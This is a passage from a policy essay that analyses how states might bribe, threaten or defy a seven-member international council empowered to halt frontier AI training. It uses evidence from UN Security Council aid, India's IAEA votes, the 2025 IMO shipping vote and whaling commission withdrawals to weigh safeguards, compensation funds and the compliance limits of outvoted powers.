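Suppose a finding needs *q* of seven votes. If member A opposes it and the other six support it, A must win over 7 − *q* of them to block it. If member B supports it and the other six oppose it, B must win over *q* − 1 of them to pass it.

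| Rule | A must win over, to block | The same, if B also opposes the finding | B must win over, to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven votes, or consensus | 0 | 0 | 6, including A |
| Six votes | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Five votes | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Four votes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B excluded, three of five votes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding stands unless five reject it | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers for A's block and B's finding add up to six in every row, so raising the required majority makes a finding harder to buy but a block easier. Under the six-vote rule, A can block a finding by bribing any one member. Under the four-vote rule, one bought vote still leaves five in favor, so A has wasted its money unless two more members sell their votes or already doubt the evidence.

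The price of a vote also differs between members. Suppose F, a poor country, expects to lose 25 units if the council misses a trigger. In an honest council with a four-vote rule, F's vote decides the result about 8% of the time, so F loses only about 2 units on average by selling it. Suppose F's price is therefore 2, G's is also 2, E's is 8, D's is 15 and C's is 20, and B will not sell. Blocking a finding then costs A 2 units under the six-vote rule, 4 under the five-vote rule, 12 under the four-vote rule, and 27 if rejecting a finding takes five votes. A briber that would lose 10 units from a halt would pay under the six-vote and five-vote rules but not in the other two cases.

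A can sometimes pay even less. Under the four-vote rule, it could promise C, D, E, F and G a small sum each for voting no, plus a very large sum to any whose no vote decides the result. Each then does better by voting no, whatever the others do. If all five vote no, the finding fails by a wide margin, so no single vote decides it and A owes only the small sums. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers of this kind in 2007.

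The rule for counting abstentions also matters, because a government can explain an abstention at home more easily than a no vote. If a finding needs a majority of all seven members, A can block it by persuading three supporters to abstain. If only votes cast count, A must persuade five to abstain or three to vote no.

### Aid to members of the Security Council

The best evidence that governments pay for votes comes from the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council. A country holds one for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately, so researchers can compare its aid before, during and after its term. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) makes this comparison for US aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001, allowing for each country's usual level of aid and for worldwide changes from year to year. US aid rose by 59% when a country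 joined the Council, and UN development aid by 8%. US aid in the sample averaged $26 million a year in 1996 dollars, so a 59% rise is about $16 million a year, far less than A would lose from a halt.

A Security Council seat might attract aid without any trade in votes, either because it draws attention to a country's needs or because the country was already becoming more prominent. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how often the *New York Times* wrote about the Council. Members received almost no extra aid in the quietest years and nearly 170% more in the busiest. Governments campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have predicted which years would be busy. US aid also rose in the year of election and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. The 59% average increase passes only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance, but the result for the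 busiest years is firmer.

Power indices suggest these votes should be nearly worthless. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each elected member less than 0.2% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index, against 19.6% for each permanent member. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, offer two reasons for paying anyway: spare votes insure against defections, and a near-unanimous resolution has more legitimacy at home and abroad. The second reason would matter more to B if it had to justify a halt than to A, which only has to prevent one.

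The same study looked at loans from the IMF, where the United States and its allies have the most votes. In data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, elected members of the Security Council were more likely to be in an IMF programme, and there was some evidence that their loans came with fewer conditions. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that elected members also got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans.

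None of this settles whether the money changes votes or rewards countries that would have voted the same way anyway. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) came closer to an answer in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* by collecting every member's vote on 2,530 draft resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Their financial comparisons start in 1960.

| Change compared with non-members | Voted with the US every time that year | Voted against the US at least once |
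|---|---|---|
| US aid | +42% | No significant change |
| IMF loans | +51% | No significant change |
| World Bank loans | +51% | No significant change |

For the World Bank, the gap between the two groups was too small to rule out chance. Without the split by voting record, a seat raised US aid by about 18%, well below the 2006 estimate.

When Dreher and colleagues also allowed for how closely each country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, a rough measure of existing friendship, the increase in US aid fell to 33%. Long-standing friendship therefore cannot explain all of the increase. They acknowledge that some other change could have affected both a government's votes and its aid. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money. If A only rewards its friends, its payments may look improper, but they do not change any finding.

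Friendly countries got more direct US aid, while less friendly ones got more money from the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice it. A rule that covered only direct aid would therefore miss many of the payments for the votes most worth buying.

Vote buying is in one respect easier to study at the International Whaling Commission, because its members vote on a single subject. Before Japan left the commission, it gave aid to many of the small member states that supported whaling. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official told an Australian broadcaster that Japan used aid to win support, though the Japanese government denied buying votes. Researchers have generally found that aid and voting records were correlated. But several of these states also depend on fishing, and had their own reasons to oppose limits on catching marine animals.

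In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed a declaration against the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32. Lifting the ban requires three quarters of the votes cast, which would have been 49 of those 65. However the pro-whaling side had won its 33 votes, it was 16 short of lifting the ban.

### Yemen and India

On November 29, 1990, the UN Security Council authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Twelve members voted yes, three more than needed, while Yemen and Cuba voted no. According to *Dirty Work* (2018), a column on Naked Capitalism, US Secretary of State James Baker reportedly called Yemen's vote the most expensive it had ever cast, and the United States then cut $70 million in aid to Yemen.

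Yemen's vote could not have changed the result, so the punishment was mainly useful as a warning to others. It did not change Yemen's own vote. Yemen had already lost far more over its position on the war, since hundreds of thousands of its workers had to leave Saudi Arabia that autumn. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, abstained. Dreher and colleagues quote a US congressman who said the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards. Zimbabwe is a better example of pressure that may have worked. When it failed to support one resolution against Iraq, the IMF reportedly threatened it with new loan conditions, and Zimbabwe went on to support eleven more.

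When India voted against Iran at the IAEA in September 2005, it stood to lose a benefit that only the United States could offer. Two months earlier, Washington had promised to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the promise needed approval from the US Congress. Early in September, Tom Lantos, a senior member of the House committee on foreign affairs, warned that India would suffer heavily for ignoring American concerns about Iran. India then voted for the non-compliance finding, while Russia and China abstained.

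The evidence linking India's votes to the US-India nuclear deal is unusually direct. In January 2006, before the vote on reporting Iran to the Security Council, the American ambassador in New Delhi said publicly that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India again voted against Iran. A year later Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time of the votes, called both votes coerced. India had also said when explaining its first vote that it did not think a finding of non-compliance was justified.

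India's government denied trading its vote, and it had other reasons to vote against Iran. It did not want another nuclear-armed state in the region, and a Pakistani smuggling network had supplied Iran's programme. By February 2006, Russia and China were voting yes too. India voted against Iran again in 2009, after the nuclear deal had won its final approvals. The deal probably affected the first vote, when India broke with Russia and China, more than the later ones. Each resolution passed comfortably and would have done so without India's vote.

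For an AI council, the closest parallel to nuclear trade would be trade in advanced chips. A could promise E a large export licence while the experts were still preparing their report, without mentioning the vote. E's government would understand that the licence was meant to influence its vote, but no document would record a bribe.

### The shipping vote of October 2025

In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization approved a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. The United States had walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against the plan's supporters (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). Even so, 63 states voted for the plan and 16 against, with 24 abstaining.

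Formal adoption was due that October. By then Washington had threatened tariffs and given more detail about its other measures. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* lists visa restrictions on sailors, extra port fees and sanctions on officials of countries that backed the plan. On October 17, states voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. China, India and Kenya, which had supported the plan in April, voted for delay, while the shipping nations Greece and Cyprus abstained. If five of the 57 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed.

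A Finnish delegate said that American lobbying concentrated on small island states and on countries where many ships are registered. Both choices make sense under the agency's rules. Each state has one vote, so a small island counts as much as China. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that the agency's tonnage test for objections also applied. That test gives a few large registries much more influence than their votes alone would.

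The change had other causes besides the threats. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea worried about higher import prices and wanted to know how the planned fund would share out its revenue. A shipping researcher at University College London called such worries "very legitimate". His group expected the cost of transporting traded goods to rise by around 5% in 2028 and by at least 20% by 2035. The vote count doesn't show how many of the 57 gave in to pressure and how many wanted better terms.

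The delay lasted longer than a year. In late November 2026, the American threats were reportedly still in force (Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal*, 2026). The chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned major registries of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan (MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2026). On December 4, the members again put off the decision without holding the special session to adopt the rules (ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

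They will instead negotiate over a weaker text in April 2027, with measures starting in 2029 at the earliest. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found that most parties still backed the original plan. The agency's head, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to carry out, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

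Unlike a bribe, a threat costs nothing if the other side gives in. The United States could threaten more than a hundred countries at once, but paying them all would have been expensive. If most of them defy a threat together, as they did in April 2025, carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. A council of seven could coordinate more easily than 176 shipping states, but A could also punish five countries more easily than sixty.

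### Safeguards and their drawbacks

A *secret ballot* prevents A from checking how F voted. A can then pay only by result, for example by promising F a reward if the finding fails. F's vote affects whether F gets the reward only when it decides the outcome, and in those cases a no vote also causes the harm of a missed trigger. The reward therefore has to exceed the full 25 units, whereas F's vote would have cost 2 in an open ballot. Secrecy also defeats Dal Bó's scheme, because A cannot tell who voted no.

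But votes are hard to keep secret in a council of seven. If everyone knows that A and B voted no, a result of five to two reveals all the other votes. The secretariat could announce only whether the finding passed, but A's intelligence services might still learn how the others voted. Secrecy also protects a government that sold its vote, and it prevents a parliament from holding a minister responsible for how they voted.

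*Published reasons* work in the opposite way. If each member has to explain its vote using the experts' report, a government that switches sides without new evidence will look suspicious. But A can also learn from the explanations whom to punish. As a compromise, the council could publish the reasons at once without names and add the names after five years. In such a small council, though, readers could often guess who wrote what, and a bribed member can always cite respectable doubts raised by A's own scientists.

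*Adding members* can make bribery cheaper if the vote is open and each seller expects the others to vote honestly. In a council of 15 with an eight-vote rule, A would need seven other members instead of three. However, each member's vote would decide the result less than 1% of the time, so a state like F would sell its vote for about 0.2 units. If ten of the members were like F, A could block a finding for less than 2 units, compared with 12 in the council of seven. With a secret ballot, the price would stay at 25 units per vote, so adding members would make bribery more expensive.

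*Drawing the members at random* from a larger pool helps protect the vote from bribes and threats made before the draw. Suppose the treaty has 40 eligible states and picks seven, four of whom must support a finding. If A has bought ten of the 40 and everyone else votes yes, A can block a finding only 5% of the time. It would need to buy 20 to have an even chance. A draw would also stop states from buying seats on the council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) found that countries that give more aid are more likely to win elected seats.

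After the draw, A knows which countries to bribe or threaten. Holding the vote two days later would leave little time for bribery, but also little time to read the evidence. The draw could pick five of B's allies, or states with no AI specialists. A and B would struggle to explain to their legislatures why a lottery had chosen the countries that could stop their companies.

*Fixed funding* from a common budget could pay for every delegation's travel and technical advisers, so that F did not need A's help to take part. The whaling commission took a small step in this direction in 2011, after press reports that others were covering some members' costs, by requiring governments to pay their dues from their own bank accounts. A could still use aid for roads or hospitals to influence F's vote, and the common budget would rely on its largest contributors, probably A and B.

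Banning aid that is tied to votes addresses the bribe directly, but the tie is hard to prove. Even with data on thousands of votes, Dreher and colleagues could not be certain that one existed. Donors also regard such ties as normal diplomacy. From 1983 to 1990, US law restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed American positions at the UN.

A more practical rule would not require proof of motive. From the experts' report until two years after the vote, A and B would have to publish any change in aid, tariffs, visas or chip licences that affected a voting member, and a panel of judges could suspend any change that treated the member worse than similar countries. A would complain that the rule interfered with ordinary foreign policy, and A might sometimes be right, for instance if F had a coup during that period. The judges would also have no way to make A obey them.

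These measures cannot all be used together, because secret ballots conflict with published reasons. A secret ballot is probably better for the finding itself, because the members most at risk are small states facing a government that can hurt them. The public can still read the experts' report and judge whether the result fits it.

### Paying openly for the cost of a halt

Some payments connected with a vote are legitimate. A halt would impose costs on some members, such as a state that hosts an idled data center or sells chips, and the others could reasonably share them. The ozone treaty is an encouraging precedent. China and India stayed out of the original 1987 agreement but joined after the parties agreed in 1990 on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

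| | Corrupt payment | Open compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A state with an interest in the result | A common fund |
| When the terms are set | Once the vote is in sight | In the treaty |
| Who receives it | Members that vote as asked | Every state with a measured loss, however it voted |
| What it depends on | The recipient's vote | The halt and its cost |
| Public record | None | Published |

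Compensation can make votes more honest. Suppose a halt would cost voter G 3 units in lost data center revenue. Without compensation, G has a reason to vote no whatever the evidence. If a compensation fund pays G 3 units, that reason disappears. If it pays 5, G profits by 2 from every halt, even one that follows a false alarm, so the fund should pay slightly less than the estimated loss.

The same reasoning applies to the leading developer states. If a justified halt costs A 10 units and B 5, and is worth 4 to each of the other five members, the group gains 5 overall. The five could pay 3.5 each into the fund, which would give A 11.5 and B 6, and all seven would be better off. But few voters in F would accept sending money to a much richer country so that its companies stop doing something dangerous. Companies might also build data centers to claim compensation for them later. The fund could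 limit this by covering only facilities that existed when the treaty was signed, or by paying A and B in other ways, such as a guaranteed share in the first system that the council judges safe to train.

The shipping talks show why a treaty should settle the formula before anyone votes. The plan's charges might have raised $11–12 billion a year between 2028 and 2030, and part of this was meant to compensate poorer countries. In October 2025 the delegates still had not agreed how to divide the money, so a state like Papua New Guinea had to weigh definite American threats against a promise of unspecified compensation. Zaritsky and Patrick note estimates that the charges might not even cover the planned rewards for clean fuels.

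Washington's conditions for a new shipping deal rule out any central fund run by the agency. If A took the same position on AI, compensation would have to go directly from one government to another. The treaty would then need to set the amounts and publish them, because a direct payment from A to F shortly after a vote looks the same whether it covers a loss or rewards a favor.

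## Checking that outvoted powers would stay and comply

Compensation reduces what A loses from a halt, but A could still disobey. If five members vote for a finding and A's government tells its companies to ignore it, training continues even though the council's decision is valid. A could also leave the treaty, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission, or refuse to join a body that can outvote it.

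### Why unanimity can be the best rule that lasts

*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) seeks to explain why so many international bodies require unanimity when most voting theory favors some kind of majority. Most of that theory assumes that outvoted members obey, but a sovereign state obeys only if it would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by defecting now.

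In an earlier version, Maggi and Morelli (2003) describe *n* members who vote again and again on joint actions. An action works only if every member takes part, and then each gets a benefit *b*. Taking part costs a supporter *l*, which is less than *b*, and an opponent *h*, which is more. If a court could enforce the vote, the best required majority would be *n*(*h* − *b*)/(*h* − *l*), rounded up. Without a court, an opponent takes part only if

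$$h-b \;\le\; \frac{d}{1-d}\,U(q)$$

The left side is what the opponent saves by refusing. The right side is the value of all later cooperation, which it loses by refusing. *U*(*q*) is a member's average gain per decision when *q* votes are required, and *d* is the weight a member puts on the next decision compared with this one. Unanimity doesn't need this condition, because no opponent ever has to act.

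Suppose that in the example council *b* is 1, *l* is 0.5 and *h* is 1.5, so supporters gain 0.5 from an action and opponents lose 0.5. If each member is equally likely to be on either side, the best enforceable majority is four votes.

| Votes required, out of seven | Average gain per member per decision | Lowest *d* at which outvoted members obey |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.895 |
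| 6 | 0.023 | 0.955 |
| 7 | 0.004 | Any |

Requiring a fifth or sixth vote makes obedience harder to sustain. An outvoted member still loses 0.5 by obeying, but the council does less good, so the member has less to lose by defecting. Maggi and Morelli prove that the best rule is either the majority that would be best if a court enforced it, when members care enough about the future, or unanimity, when they do not. Raising the requirement from four votes to five to reassure A makes A less likely to be outvoted, but no more likely to obey if it is.

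In the model, majority rule is easier to sustain in bodies that decide often, because the next decision comes sooner. If *d* is 0.9 for a decision one year away, it is only 0.59 for one five years away, too low for any majority rule in the table. An AI council might make only one or two findings in its history. A would have more reason to stay and comply if the council also did regular work that A valued, such as sharing warnings about AI incidents.

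When some issues matter much more than others, Maggi and Morelli find a range of *d* in which it is best to decide high-stakes issues by unanimity and low-stakes ones by majority. For AI, this would mean that the council updates its tests by majority and makes findings by unanimity, so A could block the decisions that most need to bind it. The short first halt suggested earlier would help here too, by lowering the stakes of a finding.

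One of the model's assumptions suits A and B well, since a halt that either of them ignores would achieve little. But the model also assumes that members choose the rule before they know which side of future issues they will be on, and A and B already know. Maggi and Morelli expect, but do not prove, that a member with less to lose from a breakup is harder to punish, and that the best rule may then give the stronger members a veto. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) presents a later model of the same kind, in which the best rule is weighted voting. In some cases the weights resemble the distribution of voting power at the UN.

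### What a halt can cost before A defies it

A simplified condition, which is not Maggi and Morelli's own formula, is easier to apply to a single halt. Let *c* be what A loses by obeying, *v* the yearly value of the regime to A, and *d* the weight A puts on next year compared with this one. A obeys if

$$c \le v\,\frac{d}{1-d}$$

The fraction is the sum of *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, with one term for each future year. If *v* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, the limit is 9. In the earlier bargaining example, A would lose 10 units from a full halt and 6 from a gentler one, so it would obey only the gentler one. If *d* were 0.8, perhaps because A's government expected the treaty to collapse soon, the limit would be 4 and A would defy both. Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, so the condition is useful mainly for working out what would make obedience more or less likely.

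If A believes that one more training run will decide the race, the condition breaks in two ways. First, A gains more by defecting. Suppose A values winning at 100 units and thinks the next run has a one in ten chance of achieving it. Defecting is then worth an extra 10 units on average, which exceeds the limit of 9 even if A loses nothing else by halting. Second, A expects the regime to end sooner, so it has less to lose by defecting. If A fears that B is training in secret and has an even chance each year of winning and ending the regime, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the limit falls from 9 to 0.8.

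The belief can have these effects even if it is wrong. Inspections that convinced A that B had stopped would reduce the fear of a secret run but not remove the temptation to make one. A would also lose less from a halt covering both states than from one covering only A, because it would keep its lead.

### Leaving, staying out and objecting

Japan obeyed the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling for a long time before it left the commission. The commission adopted the ban in 1982, and Japan stayed for more than 30 years afterward, although it went on catching whales under research permits. On September 13, 2018, members adopted a declaration supporting the ban by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). The next day they rejected Japan's proposals for letting supporters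 and opponents of whaling coexist. The commission recorded 27 votes for, 41 against and two abstentions, and the proposals needed three quarters of the votes cast, or 51 of 68.

That December Japan announced that it would leave on June 30, 2019. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) said the meeting had shown that states with different views could not coexist in the commission. In terms of the simplified condition, Japan no longer expected much from staying, though the ban had not suddenly become more burdensome. This is Japan's own account, which also mentioned the coastal communities that whaling supports.

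Japan still followed some of the commission's rules after leaving. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters but stopped whaling in the Antarctic. In its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the Government of Japan promised to set catch limits by the commission's method, hunt only species that the commission's scientists had found abundant, and keep sharing data. The commission also survived. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that it had 89 member governments in October 2026, when a new attempt to reopen the way to commercial whaling failed. By contrast, if A left an AI treaty but kept using the council's tests, its companies could still train past the trigger.

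Japan also gave six months' notice. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of AI systems would roughly triple in that time. An AI treaty could keep a halt binding on a member that leaves after the experts report, though a government willing to defy the halt might ignore that clause too.

The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, so it has never been at risk of being outvoted there. It objected to the seabed mining part of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, and in 1994 other states rewrote much of that part to bring it in. They dropped compulsory transfers of mining technology and limits on production, and reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Persuading A's negotiators may not be enough if its legislature also has to agree.

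For decades, staying out made little practical difference to seabed mining. Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* reports that the US regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had issued exploration permits but never a commercial mining permit, partly because the technology was lacking and the economics were poor. Better technology and competition for minerals have since made mining more attractive. The United States licenses such mining under its own 1980 law and changed its rules in January 2026 to speed up permits, as Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* explains. A decision on a permit for The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to mine in international waters was due by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining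 Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The timing fits the simplified condition, since the United States moved towards mining on its own once it had more to gain from it. But the United States never joined, so it broke no promise, and the case is better evidence about whether states will join than about whether members will comply.

The United States has objected even to an AI body that has no power to give it orders. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. On February 12, 2026, it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that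 authoritarian regimes might influence, as quoted in Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States also told the Assembly that such technologies "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", which is close to the belief that breaks the condition.

The vote did not test compliance, because it required almost nothing of either the United States, which objected, or China, which voted in favor. China's vote therefore does not show that it would accept a finding against a Chinese company. The panel went ahead with two Americans among its members. By June it had co-chairs and was due to produce a first report, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026). States can evidently set up an expert body over American objections, but the American statement makes it hard to expect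 that the United States would comply with a binding finding.

### Why an outvoted power might still obey

Powerful states sometimes obey rulings they dislike. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. WTO judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The EU prepared to retaliate against about $2 billion of American goods, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the ruling. Bush said the tariffs had served their purpose, and American manufacturers that used steel had also been lobbying against them.

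The size of the threat probably mattered. In 2005 Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, but the arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by only $21 million a year, and the United States had still not complied more than a decade later. A good general record of compliance may not show that states would comply with a halt either. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that states often comply because treaties require little more than they would have done anyway, and a halt would require much more. Great powers can also dispute whether a decision is valid at all, as Russia and China have done in rejecting the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

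A finding could strengthen people inside A who already want a halt. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed some of their work. An official finding would give them something firmer to cite than one company's judgment of its own model. It would also let a cautious company stop without looking as if it had fallen behind. But nobody has made such a finding yet, so the evidence for these effects is indirect. Opponents could also present the finding as foreign interference, much as Lovelace did with the panel.

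Supporters of a halt would have more power if they could go to court. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that the Center and another conservation group sued NOAA in September 2026 for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application, relying on the American law of 1980. An AI treaty could similarly require each member to pass, in advance, a law that makes training past a finding illegal at home. A's legislature could repeal the law, but that would take time and a public vote.

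Other states also have some leverage through chips and markets. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines from China since 2019. This has held back China's chip industry, but Chinese companies still train advanced models. Nobody has tried the same against the United States, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Chips already installed in A would also keep working, so a supply cutoff would hinder A's later training runs more than the one the council wanted to stop.

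In the simplified condition, a yearly penalty of *s* adds to the value of obeying, so the limit becomes (*v* + *s*)*d*/(1 − *d*). With the earlier values, a permanent penalty of just over 0.11 units a year would make A accept the full halt, which would lose it 10 units. If the others would stop penalizing A after two years, the penalty would have to be nearly 0.6 units a year. If A also expected to gain 10 units from its chance of winning the race, even a permanent penalty would have to exceed 1.2 units a year, which is more than the regime is worth to A each year.

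Market pressure can also prolong a dispute. Schneider and Slantchev, in *Abiding by the Vote*, describe how EU rules on genetically modified crops cut the trade in American modified corn from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. The United States challenged the rules at the WTO and threatened to cut off aid to African countries that restricted such imports.

Schneider and Slantchev propose a way to carry out decisions that does not depend on how much members value the future. Members hand resources to a neutral agent in advance, and the agent acts if enough of them vote yes. For an AI halt, the agent could control the renewals that keep AI chips running, as in Aarne and Petrie's proposal. An outvoted A would then have to break the chips' locks to continue, rather than just ignore the decision.

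However, the model assumes that all members have equal resources and that a member's position today doesn't predict its position tomorrow. Neither assumption holds for A, which has far more computing power than the others and would probably oppose every finding against its own companies. A would also have to hand over control before any finding, and a government that objects to a panel with no powers is unlikely to do that.
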